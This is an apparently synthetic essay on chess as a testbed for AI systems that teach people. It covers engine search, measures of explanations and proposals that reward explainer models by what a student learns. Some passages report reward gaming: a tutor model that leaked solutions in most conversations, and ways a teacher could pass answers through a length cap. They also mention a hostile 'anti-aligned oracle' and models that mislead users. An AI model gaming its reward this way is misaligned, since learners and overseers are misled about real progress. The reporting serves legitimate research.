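# Chess as a testbed for AI that teaches people instead of only explaining its outputs

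## How chess engines work and how explanations are judged

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, usually by searching through possible continuations and using a learned evaluation to judge the positions it reaches. The engine Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and the open-source engine Stockfish now outplays any human, even on old or low-end hardware. But an engine's output does little to teach people how to play well. It consists of a move, a numerical score and a line of play, and a player who copies the move may be no better at finding the next one.

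Björnsson (2024) surveyed attempts to make chess programs explainable and argued that developers had long put playing strength ahead of giving reasons that people can understand. Many researchers have responded by explaining single moves or evaluations. Others want a stricter test of whether people play better without the system after learning from it. Chess suits this test because a student's moves can be marked against an engine's answers, which are close to correct.

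### Search and evaluation

A chess program searches by listing its own legal moves, then every reply to each, then its answers to those, down to some depth, which programmers count in half-moves, or "plies". An evaluation function gives the position at the end of each line a number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. The program then works backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that White always picks the branch with the highest number and Black the branch with the lowest. For example, if one White move leads to +5 against a careless reply but only +0.3 against the best one, and another leads to at least +0.8 whatever Black does, minimax selects the second.

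The number of possible positions limits how deep an engine can search. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and players usually have more later. Stockfish's developers estimate that a search without shortcuts would get no deeper than eight to ten plies, even at millions of positions a second, so engines prune the search. Alpha-beta pruning drops a branch as soon as it provably cannot affect the choice of move. Once one reply makes a move worse than an alternative, the engine can skip the remaining replies. Stockfish also discards moves that merely look poor, and re-explores some of them later at greater depth. At high depths, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per ply out of the 20 to 40 available, which is why it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

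Stockfish's evaluation function used to be readable. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, lists the thirteen named terms that the hand-written version added together, including material, mobility, king safety and passed pawns. A player could at least see which term favoured White. The developers then added a small neural network, a function whose many adjustable numbers are set by training and, unlike the earlier terms, have no names. This change immediately increased Stockfish's playing strength by about 80 points.

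### Policy, value and self-play

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started from the rules and random play, with no hand-written chess knowledge. Researchers later taught its concepts to grandmasters. AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move, in effect a first guess about which moves to examine. The value is the expected result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

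AlphaZero's search, Monte Carlo tree search, uses both outputs. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, written for the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, which follows the same algorithm, sets out the loop. Each "visit" starts from the position on the board and follows moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and its value goes into the running average of every position along the path. At each step the visit takes the move with the highest score on

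$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1 + N}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ its policy probability, $N$ the number of visits it has had, $N_{\text{parent}}$ the number its parent position has had, and $c$ a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Suppose the parent has had 16 visits and $c$ is 1. A move with a probability of 0.5, nine visits and an average value of 0.20 scores 0.20 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.40. A second move with a probability of 0.3, one visit and an average value of zero scores 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.60, so the search visits it next, despite its lower average. Each visit shrinks the second move's bonus, so if its values stay poor, the search returns to the first move. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. AlphaZero searched only about 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for the version of Stockfish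 it played, and lost none of their 100 games.

Training consists of self-play. The program plays both sides of a game, using search for every move, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value $v$ towards the actual result $z$. The second pulls the policy $p$ towards $\pi$, the share of visits that the search gave each move. The third keeps the parameters small (its $c$ is a different constant). No term rewards the network for being understandable. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that search improves on the network's first guesses, so the self-play games are slightly better than the ones the network has already learned from. The cycle can then repeat. Eventually the policy plays well without search, as *The Algorithm Is Not the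 Behavior* (2025) notes of a Leela network.

The two designs have since converged. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had rescored. Its developers say it ranks first in engine championships, though *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played. A few other engines are built to predict the move a human of a given strength would play.

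### What an engine tells a player

Engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +1.00, or 100 centipawns, once meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. In current versions of Stockfish, it means that White has a 50% chance of winning, while 0.00 means a nearly certain draw. The developers calibrated this scale on fast games that Stockfish played against itself, so +1.00 is a forecast for two equal engines. It does not necessarily hold for two club players, who may find the side with the advantage much harder to play.

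Besides the number, the engine outputs a principal variation, the sequence of moves it calculates as best for both sides. This shows good play but leaves out the refutations of the moves a learner would have tried. Websites use Stockfish's evaluations to label moves as blunders or brilliancies, since Stockfish doesn't produce those labels itself.

When few pieces remain, a tablebase can replace the engine's estimate with the correct result. It stores the result and best moves for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, including kings. Programmers build it backwards from checkmate, as Lichess' *Op1* describes. The program marks a position as won if some move reaches a position already known to be lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move reaches a position known to be won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and any unmarked positions are draws. Captures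 lead to positions in smaller tables, so those tables must be built first.

The complete seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In one of those positions, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. The free chess server Lichess now offers part of the eight-piece set, though the full set is not expected soon. The partial set includes an ending from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that moving a bishop into the corner was the only way to draw that ending. The tablebase gives the same result instantly but doesn't explain it.

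### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, in which the gap between two players predicts their expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

When a 2500 player faces a 2300 player, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 1/(1 + 0.316) ≈ 0.76 per game, or about 76 points over 100 games. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, also gives 0.76.

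The 76% is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, so the chance of winning is lower. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) fits a formula to about 7.7 million tournament games. It gives the stronger player, with the white pieces, roughly 60% wins, 33% draws and 7% losses, which works out to an expected score of about 76%.

After a game, FIDE adjusts each player's rating by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. For an established adult player rated 2300, the constant is normally 20. Their expected score against a player rated 2500 is 0.24, so a win earns them 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points. Because an improvement takes many games to show up in a rating, a teaching experiment that lasts an afternoon needs a faster measure, such as accuracy on test positions. Ratings from different pools of opponents or different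 speeds of play are also hard to compare. Stockfish's developers say it is almost impossible to rate their engine on the human scale, since a person would first have to score at least a handful of wins and draws against it.

### Four ways to judge an explanation

Language models now write many chess explanations. A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by predicting one after another. In training by reward, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. AlphaZero learned in the same general way, with the result of the game as the score. It is much less obvious how to score an explanation, and there are at least four candidates.

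Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what caused a model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A program trained on human-written explanations can produce highly plausible ones with no guarantee of fidelity. Nobody can directly observe why a network produced an output, so researchers measure fidelity with indirect tests, which can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validation as an open problem.

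Some of these tests are easy to run in chess. A concept here is a pattern or idea that applies to many positions and bears on which move is good. Pálsson trained versions of Stockfish's network with and without a given concept in the training data, then played them against each other to measure how much the concept affected playing strength. Pálsson compared the results with a popular shortcut, which checks how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept in the network's internal activity. The two measures correlated only moderately, so a network can carry information about king safety, for example, without that information affecting its evaluations much.

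Preference is how highly people or a judging model rate an explanation. It is the easiest of the four to collect. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, for example, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had a language model judge the coherence of chess explanations. But *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that how much people trust or like an explanation design may not predict how well they perform with it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures, but does not show experimentally, that training a language model to give answers people prefer might even reduce fidelity.

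The remaining two measures concern what people can do. Assisted performance is how well a person plays while the advice or explanation is available. Retained skill is how well the person plays new positions afterwards, without help. Three experiments in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), on decisions outside chess, suggest that improving assisted performance does not always improve retained skill. People who saw a recommendation together with an explanation made better decisions than people without help, but learned nothing. The same happened when people made their own choice before seeing the AI's advice. They both decided better and learned only when they received an explanation without a recommendation and had to reach the decision themselves.

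### One fork, five explanations

In one example position, White has a king on g1, a knight on d5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h3. Black has a king on g8, a queen on c8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's move. A knight is much weaker than a queen, but this one can move to e7, where it checks the king and attacks the queen at the same time, which chess players call a fork. Black has to move the king, and White then takes the queen and is a knight ahead.

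Suppose a program draws an arrow from d5 to e7. Anyone who follows it finds the winning move, so assisted performance is about as high as it can be, but retained skill may be zero. There is no particular reason to expect the same player to succeed in a new position, without an arrow, where a knight can jump to c7 and fork a king on e8 and a rook on a8. Fidelity hardly applies, since the arrow shows the program's choice without indicating what caused it.

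A sentence might do better: "The knight attacks the king and queen together, and the king has to move, so the queen falls." Most learners would probably like this, and it describes a relation between pieces that can recur on other squares. Its fidelity is uncertain, though, because the engine may have favoured the move for other reasons. The policy may have given it a high probability, or search visits that led to capturing the queen may have returned high values, and the network need not contain anything that corresponds to "fork". One could move the queen to b8, out of the knight's reach, and run the engine again. If it no longer favoured moving the knight to e7, that would show that the queen's square matters, but not that the network represents forks.

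A log of the search, with the probability, visit count and average value of every move, would score far higher on fidelity, though it still omits how the network arrived at its numbers. A beginner would learn only which move is at the top of the list. At the other extreme, a language model could write that the knight goes to e7 "to tighten White's grip on the centre". This names the right move, so assisted performance would be the same as with the arrow, and a judge who doesn't calculate might rate the prose well. But the reason it gives for why the move wins is false, and a student who believed it would learn to put knights on e7 for a bad reason.

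Finally, the program could withhold the move and ask whether there is a square from which the knight attacks both king and queen. Some players wouldn't find it, so players would perform worse with this help than with the arrow. But they would have to work out the answer themselves, as participants did in the only condition of *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* where people learned anything.

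## The argument that explaining a model's output is not enough

An arrow from d5 to e7 and a log of the search both explain the same knight move in some sense, yet a beginner would learn little from either. Several researchers have drawn a general conclusion from gaps like this. Their reasoning is spread over a number of papers and talks, and it can be put in four steps:

1. People want explanations of AI systems for several purposes, and one of them is to learn from a system that outperforms them.
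2. An explanation can be faithful or well liked and still teach nothing.
3. Methods that describe a model in existing human concepts miss whatever only the model knows.
4. So where learning is the purpose, the system should aim to teach, and researchers should judge it by what people learn.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. The third is about what is worth teaching, and it matters most for people who already know nearly everything others know about the subject.

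### Learning as one purpose among several

Few people would dispute the first premise. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an early overview, already listed learning from the system as a reason to want explanations, along with verifying the system, improving it and complying with the law. Eric Chu, who worked on explanations at the MIT Media Lab, gives a similar list of four uses in *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*:

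- human-AI collaboration, where the explanation helps a person perform better on a given task
- model debugging, where it gives insight into a training run or a single prediction
- model certification, where it helps someone approve the model's overall behaviour against a set standard
- AI pedagogy, where the model acts as a tutor on tasks at which it outperforms people

Chu was most interested in the fourth. Tasks where machines outperformed people were hard to find at the time, and chess was one of the few obvious candidates.

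People can benefit from learning a skill that a machine already has. Chess players, for example, need their own skill because they may not consult an engine during a game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extend the case to medicine. They argue that a system that diagnoses cancer better than doctors is useful as it stands, but that doctors who understood its rationale could combine it with their own ability to generalise and perhaps make new discoveries. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) goes further and treats machine learning that helps people improve at their tasks as the field's ultimate goal, an idea that dates back to the AI researcher Donald Michie.

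### Explanations that teach nothing

Chu concluded that interpretability methods "aren't very useful" for improving human-AI collaboration. This conclusion seems to rest on a randomised trial that Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) describe in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* They asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of faces in photographs. Some people guessed alone, some saw a model's prediction, and others saw both the prediction and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model. Some maps were computed from the model itself, some were computed from a second model that the researchers had trained to rely on the background, and some were generated at random.

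| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanation, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the flawed model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The model's prediction helped, but adding a map made no statistically significant difference. Introducing the model as an AI named Pat, without a map, also gave an average error of 8.0 years. Yet people rated even the random maps as fairly reasonable.

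This is good evidence that people can approve of an explanation that doesn't help them. It is weaker evidence about teaching, because Chu and colleagues tested people's age guesses only with the model's help, not later without it. It also doesn't show that a *faithful* explanation can be useless, since these maps may not be faithful. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, recounts in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* how researchers in 2018 randomised the weights of a trained image network and got saliency maps that looked almost the same as before. Later work proved that a family of these methods, including the one in the age trial, cannot be relied on to do better than guessing at whether a feature affects the output.

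*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), a study of flashcards, comes closer to measuring learning. It compared the mnemonics that students said were more helpful with the ones that let them learn a word's definition in fewer attempts. When students rated mnemonics one at a time, their ratings agreed with the learning result for 51% of 73 pairs. When they chose directly between two mnemonics, agreement fell to 41% of 59 pairs. The samples are small and the study measured only short-term learning, but students often favored the less effective mnemonic.

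However, ordinary explanations can teach people something. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol content. During training, some of them saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how the result would have changed if the inputs had been different. In a later test on new cases, this group was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for people who had seen causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. But the gain was under five percentage points, and the "AI" was a known formula, which is much easier to explain than a neural network.

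Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are more optimistic in *Explainable AI*, arguing that explanation methods combined with causal reasoning let people learn from models in science and engineering, for example by extracting the mechanism behind a model's predictions. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Both sides would agree that a scientist who extracts a mechanism and then correctly predicts a new experiment without the model has learned something. The second premise is only that an explanation's accuracy or popularity is not enough to show that this has happened.

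### What only the machine knows

The third premise is usually stated in terms of two overlapping sets. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of the AlphaZero study, uses H for human knowledge, including concepts and the abilities they make possible, and M for machine knowledge. M∩H is the knowledge they share, and M−H is the knowledge unique to the machine. Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability research has tried to "shoehorn" all of M into the overlap. A researcher who checks a network for king safety, passed pawns and other ideas from chess books can at best find things that people already knew.

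Their standard example of M−H is from Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with move 37 of a game against him. According to Kim, people can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, over pages of detail, but still don't know how to generalise it.

One surprising move doesn't show that there is a body of such knowledge, so Schut and colleagues looked for more general evidence in chess. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in which the network's internal activity varied. At the last layer of the main part of the network, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. Before the positions entered the network, the counts were nearly equal, at 728 and 730. Schut and colleagues treat the count as an informal proxy for the number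 of concepts, but it is a loose one. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so its network may respond in more varied ways to the kind of position it was trained on.

The overlap is also large. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activity, even though the program never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues define M−H to include new connections between familiar ideas, and they describe one of their discovered concepts as a combination of strategies that players know individually from other contexts. They exclude strength that comes purely from computing power from M−H. If that accounts for most of an engine's advantage over people, M−H will contain less to teach than one would expect from the engine's rating.

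It is also unclear whether existing words could describe concepts that only machines have. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble something people already know, because the words come with old ideas attached. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, therefore propose coining new words for machine concepts. They partly grant the objection that a longer description in existing words would do, but reply that it would be awkward to use and hard to combine with other ideas, whereas a short word like "house" can be built into "houseboat" and "courthouse". Chess players already use short words of this kind, such as "fork" and "pin". But this reply makes the third premise more modest, because existing vocabulary may still be able to convey what the machine knows, if clumsily.

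Hewitt and colleagues also argue that the gap won't close by itself as models improve. Models became more like people while they were catching up, but a system that surpasses people will know more that people don't. This is plausible for grandmasters, who have little left to learn from other players. But most of what would help a club player is already in M∩H, in books they haven't read or haven't absorbed, so a teaching system could help them a lot without discovering anything new.

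### Learning as the measure and as the objective

Kim's talk gives a practical reason for the conclusion. Researchers, Kim included, spent years developing saliency methods without a measurable goal, so they couldn't tell that they were making no progress. Testing whether people had learned something would have shown them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) compare the ideal system to a teacher who measures success by the student's comprehension. They want language models to converse with the user, keep track of what the user does and doesn't understand, and adapt accordingly. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) proposes a similar check for everyday use, in which a student who has solved a problem with an AI's hint is given the same problem with one condition changed, to see what the student can now work out.

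*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) summarises three more results from outside chess that support measuring learning separately from assisted performance. Buçinca and colleagues optimised decision support for both accuracy and learning, and learning improved less consistently than accuracy. Bastani and colleagues found that people performed worse on their own after unrestricted AI assistance. Kestin and colleagues found that a structured AI tutor helped students learn.

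Judging a system by what people learn from it is a weaker demand than training it for that purpose. Some developers want to do both. *Teaching Teachers How to Teach* (2025), for example, proposes rewarding a model for its student's scores. Someone could accept judging a system this way and still be wary of training it this way, because a system rewarded for test scores might raise them without making the student better at chess, such as by drilling positions that closely resemble the test.

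Measuring what people learn has its own problems. Kim and colleagues note that users differ in background and needs, that a model may respond differently to small changes in what users write, and that each user's replies affect the rest of the conversation. This makes it hard to reproduce a result or isolate its cause. A learning test also needs people, and often a lot of their time, whereas a fidelity test can run on a computer overnight.

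### What plain explanation is still for

Explanations still need to be faithful to the model. Suppose a programming error causes an engine to misjudge positions where stalemate is possible. A developer who asks why it avoided a winning line needs to know about the error. A good lesson on stalemate might improve the developer's chess, but it would not help fix the bug. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal also needs a faithful explanation. Kim and colleagues concede this, though they argue for teaching. They think methods that inspect a model's internals may be a better fit for audits and other high-stakes safety work, because their conversational approach may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead its user.

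Conversely, a good lesson may misstate the model's real reasons. Chess teachers tell beginners that a queen is worth nine points and a knight or bishop three. This is an excellent first lesson because it stops beginners from giving up a queen for a knight. But nobody gave AlphaZero those numbers, and it sometimes sacrifices its queen for a long-term advantage, so the point system would be a poor account of how it chooses moves.

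The argument therefore has little bearing on three of Chu's four uses. Debugging and certification depend on an explanation's fidelity to the model, and collaboration can be judged by how well people perform with the model's help. Fidelity also matters in teaching when no one can check the lesson independently. A doctor who learns a false rule from a diagnostic system may not find out for years, whereas a chess student can test a rule against an engine the same day.

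### The case for chess

That ability to check claims is a large part of why researchers propose testing the argument in chess. Computer scientists have long called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is cheap and easy to study. In the editorial *New horizons*, Winands writes that Björnsson's survey, published in the same journal, argues that chess should now play this role for explainable AI.

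Pálsson gives more specific reasons. A game is a closed system, so no uncontrolled outside factor can affect a decision. Researchers can check an explanation against later positions, for example by playing out the replies to a move that supposedly wins a pawn by force. They can also measure how much a concept adds to an engine's strength, as in the experiments with Stockfish's network. Chess in particular has centuries of teaching literature for players at every level. Older evaluation functions also have named terms that define many chess ideas, and researchers can compare a network with those definitions.

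Some of the reasons Pálsson gives are difficulties that make chess a demanding test. An explanation must cover both the engine's network and its search, as well as what the opponent wants to do.

The human side of chess matters as much for teaching. Elo ratings and weekly tournaments establish who the strongest players are. Kim contrasts this with medicine, where good doctors disagree, so it is hard to say whose knowledge is the most advanced or whether an expert has learned something new. In chess, a researcher can test whether a grandmaster has learned something by giving them unseen positions before and after a lesson. The enormous record of human games also provides an estimate of what humans know (H), and Schut and colleagues used that record to look for concepts missing from it.

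### What chess leaves out

Chess is a convenient testbed because both players see the whole board and luck plays no part in the game, but many of the decisions people most want help with lack these features. In poker or a business negotiation, people have to act on guesses about what others know, and a good decision can turn out badly by chance. A teacher would have to convey how to weigh those guesses, and the student's results would be a less reliable sign of whether the lesson had worked.

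Chess players also agree on the goal. A patient and a doctor may disagree about how much discomfort an extra year of life is worth, and then there is no single standard for scoring a student's decisions. Finally, a chess player picks from a few dozen legal moves, while a manager or a diplomat has countless options, including some that nobody has thought of, so no engine can rank them all.

Epoch AI says that "the broader significance of chess is low", but uses it in *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark for language models, because it is cheap and plausibly measures planning and spatial reasoning. In *Seeking feedback on this AI Safety proposal*, Ozzie Gooen suggests starting with games like chess and moving on to simplified versions of *Civilization*, a strategy game in which players build societies.

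A success in chess would therefore show that teaching can work under unusually good conditions. A failure would not rule out success in other subjects. Engines may be hard to learn from because so much of their strength is calculation that no person could carry out. A subject in which the machine's advantage lay in better general ideas might be easier to teach, even with hidden information and disputed goals.

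### Can the skill be taught at all?

*Challenge* (DanielFilan, 2021) dared readers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Filan's main concern was safety, because people are trying to build very capable neural networks without understanding the computations inside them. A Go program seemed a concrete case to practise on. Someone who succeeded should be able to predict how the program would respond to a new strategy without running it, and to write a new program that played the same way without copying the network's weights. They would also have to do this for the current best program, so their understanding would need to keep up as programs improved.

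Many of those who replied doubted that this was possible, or that it was clear what it meant. One commenter suggested that much of the program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features, with weights that predict wins but have no simpler description. The same commenter gave chess tablebases as a more extreme example, since a person can fully understand how a tablebase is built and still be unable to play the endings it covers. Richard Ngo objected to the word "know" and compared the task to turning an athlete's instincts into a list of statements. Filan accepted that success would take a massive effort, and estimated ten person-years or more.

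Other replies offered easier versions of the goal. One was a system that could answer any question about what the program knows. This is trivial for a tablebase, which can report that a given position is a win for White. That would satisfy some auditors, but it wouldn't teach anyone to play. Nisan suggested a version closer to teaching, asking whether someone could compress the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professional players. The course could leave out whatever isn't useful and express much of the rest in concepts that professionals already have. Another commenter tentatively guessed that Go programs might be easier to learn from than chess engines, because more of their advantage lies in judging positions and less in tactics many moves deep.

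A related worry is that demanding reasons can do harm. Critics of the demand for transparent reasoning point out that AlphaGo's search is easy to lay out as a series of positions, but its network's evaluation of those positions is more like intuition, built up over a huge number of games. One could have the program present a few lines of play that happen to agree with the evaluation as its reasons. These might convince a student while giving them only a superficial idea of why the position was good. Worse, a student who refuted one of the lines might reject an evaluation that was correct. Likewise, a human master who had to play only the moves they could best justify in words would probably become a weaker player.

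This objection is serious for teaching through stated reasons but less so for teaching in general, because people acquire feelings of this kind too. A strong player's sense that a position is promising comes largely from having seen thousands of others, and coaches have long trained it with well-chosen puzzles as well as with words. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters this way, showing them example positions and AlphaZero's moves in them, with no verbal explanation.

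## Proposals to reward an explainer for what its student learns

Training a system on how well it teaches takes thousands of explanations, and testing human students on each one would be too slow and expensive. Most proposals therefore use a student model, a weaker program that stands in for a human learner, and check the results with people later.

### Four proposals

Ozzie Gooen wants AI systems to make people better at strategy instead of just telling them what to do. Gooen proposes a benchmark in which a strong language model writes advice for a weak one. For example, GPT-4 would search for English prompts that make GPT-2 play chess as well as possible. The benchmark could heavily penalize prompts that people can't understand and cap the amount of advice, for example at 100 bits. Gooen expects good advice to name what matters in a certain type of position, though the most effective advice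 might be a long decision tree. GPT-4 could also use a lot of extra computation to write advice for a copy of itself that has to choose moves without that extra computation. In some experiments, researchers would give people the advice and measure how much their moves improved.

*Teaching Teachers How to Teach* proposes a training method based on a similar idea. A teacher model has knowledge that a student model lacks, and it writes several explanations. The program puts each one into the student's prompt, asks the student questions about the subject and has a grader mark the answers. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) then makes the teacher more likely to write explanations like the ones that scored well. The post suggests starting with optimal play in a simple game, and it reports no results. Schut and colleagues had also used a student program, to check which of AlphaZero's concepts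 were teachable, but their student learned from example positions instead of text.

A challenge on the forum LessWrong, which its author half-seriously calls "Eliciting Latent Chess Knowledge", is to build a program that explains the moves of top engines and grandmasters as well as the best human analysts do. The author suggests restrictions that would make it harder:

- The training data may contain no analysis by human players above a certain rating, though the program may consult an engine. The lower the rating, the less the program can copy and the more it has to work out from the engine.
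- The program may explore only a limited number of positions with the engine for each move it explains.
- The same training process has to produce a world-class analyst for another game, such as Go or Othello, without substantial changes.

Strong players would rate the results, so the challenge would reward what they prefer. To reward teaching, it would have to use a student's results instead of their ratings. The author also concedes that it is hard to reward the actual reason for a move without also rewarding the reason a human would give for it.

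In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) propose training two kinds of chess adviser, which they call oracles because they can only send and receive messages. Training rewards a friendly oracle when the player it advises wins, and an anti-aligned oracle when that player loses. The player knows how likely each kind is, but not which one it has. A message might contain one move, several moves, or moves with justifications. The player is also a program during training, and people can take its place later. Miller and colleagues want to know when advice from a much stronger and possibly hostile system is worth following, so they would measure how well the player performs with advice rather than how much skill it retains afterward.

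### The choice of test positions

Despite these differences, one formula captures most of what the proposals have in common:

$$R(e) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\bigl[s(x \mid e) - s(x)\bigr] - \lambda\,\ell(e)$$

Here $R(e)$ is the reward for the explanation $e$, $T$ is the set of test positions, and $|T|$ is their number. The student's score on position $x$, such as the percentage of attempts in which it finds the best move, is $s(x \mid e)$ with the explanation and $s(x)$ without it. The explanation's length in words or bits is $\ell(e)$, and $\lambda$ is the number of points deducted per word or bit.

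None of the proposals contains exactly this formula. Gooen would cap the length instead of penalizing it. *Teaching Teachers How to Teach* doesn't subtract $s(x)$. This makes no difference when one student takes one fixed test, because subtracting it would change every explanation's reward by the same amount. Miller and colleagues would use the result of a game as the score, with its sign reversed for the anti-aligned oracle.

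The formula doesn't specify which positions go into $T$, and the choice matters a great deal. In an invented example, a student finds the best move 40% of the time, both in the position the teacher is about to explain and in new ones. Explanation A only names the best move. Explanation B gives a rule that applies to many positions but takes some skill to use.

| | Explained position | Gain | New positions | Gain |
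|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| A: names the move | 100% | +60 | 40% | 0 |
| B: states a rule | 70% | +30 | 55% | +15 |

If the test uses only the explained position, A earns twice as much as B, and training produces a teacher that names moves. Training favours the rule if the test uses only new positions, because A then earns nothing. In a mixed test where a share $p$ of the questions use the explained position, A earns $60p$ points and B earns $30p + 15(1-p)$, so A earns more whenever $p$ is above one third.

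A penalty for length can also fail if it is too large. Suppose A has 5 words, B has 25, and the teacher loses 0.1 points per word. On new positions A's reward is −0.5 and B's is 12.5, so the rule still earns far more. But if the penalty were more than 0.6 points per word, B's reward would be negative too, and the teacher would do best to write nothing.

Capping how much information the teacher can send doesn't stop it from sending answers either. Picking one of 35 legal moves takes $\log_2 35 \approx 5.13$ bits, so a 100-bit cap leaves room for 19 complete moves (100/5.13 ≈ 19.5). A teacher that knew the test positions and their order could pass on the answers to 19 of them. If the student had already narrowed each choice down to three moves, 100 bits would cover 63 positions. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so the same cap allows about a sentence of ordinary advice.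 Any cap low enough to block a list of answers would probably block most useful rules too. It seems better to draw the test positions after the teacher has finished writing, from a set much too large to list.

### Results from training on student models

Most of the evidence comes from outside chess. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, trained a program that explains a model's output by highlighting words or parts of an image. Their student had to predict the model's output, whether or not the model was right. The student learned from examples with highlights, then made predictions on other examples without highlights. The training procedure adjusted the highlights according to how accurate those predictions were.

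On film reviews, a student trained on 500 examples agreed with the model 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best of five standard explanation methods, and 91.5% with the optimised explanations. With 2,000 examples, the optimised explanations had a smaller lead over the best standard method, 92.8% to 91.5%, and on images the benefit was only one or two percentage points. Three volunteers ranked the optimised highlights as the closest to how they would explain the images themselves, but Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether people learned anything from them.

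Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, come closer to ordinary teaching. At the company Sakana AI, they gave a language model maths and coding problems along with the solutions, and trained it to write the reasoning in between. Their reward has two parts:

$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

The term $r^{\text{SS}}$ is higher when the student, given the explanation, assigns a higher probability to the correct solution. A teacher could raise it by repeating the solution. To discourage this, the term $r^{\text{KL}}$ compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each word of the explanation when the teacher has been given the solution and the student only the problem. A sudden jump to the answer is likely for the teacher but unlikely for the student, so it receives a large penalty, weighted by $\lambda$.

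Cetin and colleagues then trained new students on the finished explanations and tested them on other problems without help, which is about as close as programs get to retained skill. A student with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three benchmarks of maths and graduate-level science, up from 39.2% before training. The same student averaged 46.6% when it learned instead from reasoning that far larger models had written and developers had cleaned up. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 73.2% with the small teacher's explanations and 71.5% with the larger models' reasoning. These leads are modest, and the smaller student was ahead by only one problem on the one benchmark with just 30 problems. Still, it is impressive that such a small teacher came out ahead. The same approach would suit chess, where an engine can supply the best move and a language model only has to explain it.

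### Leaked answers

The problem with explanation A from the example also occurs in practice. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a maths tutor through conversations with a student model. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again with the tutor's words still in its prompt. When the reward depended only on the student's success, the student's solve rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a judging model rejected the tutoring. With a penalty of 1.5, the tutor gave away the solution in 5.4% of conversations, and the gain in solve rate fell to 21.2 points.

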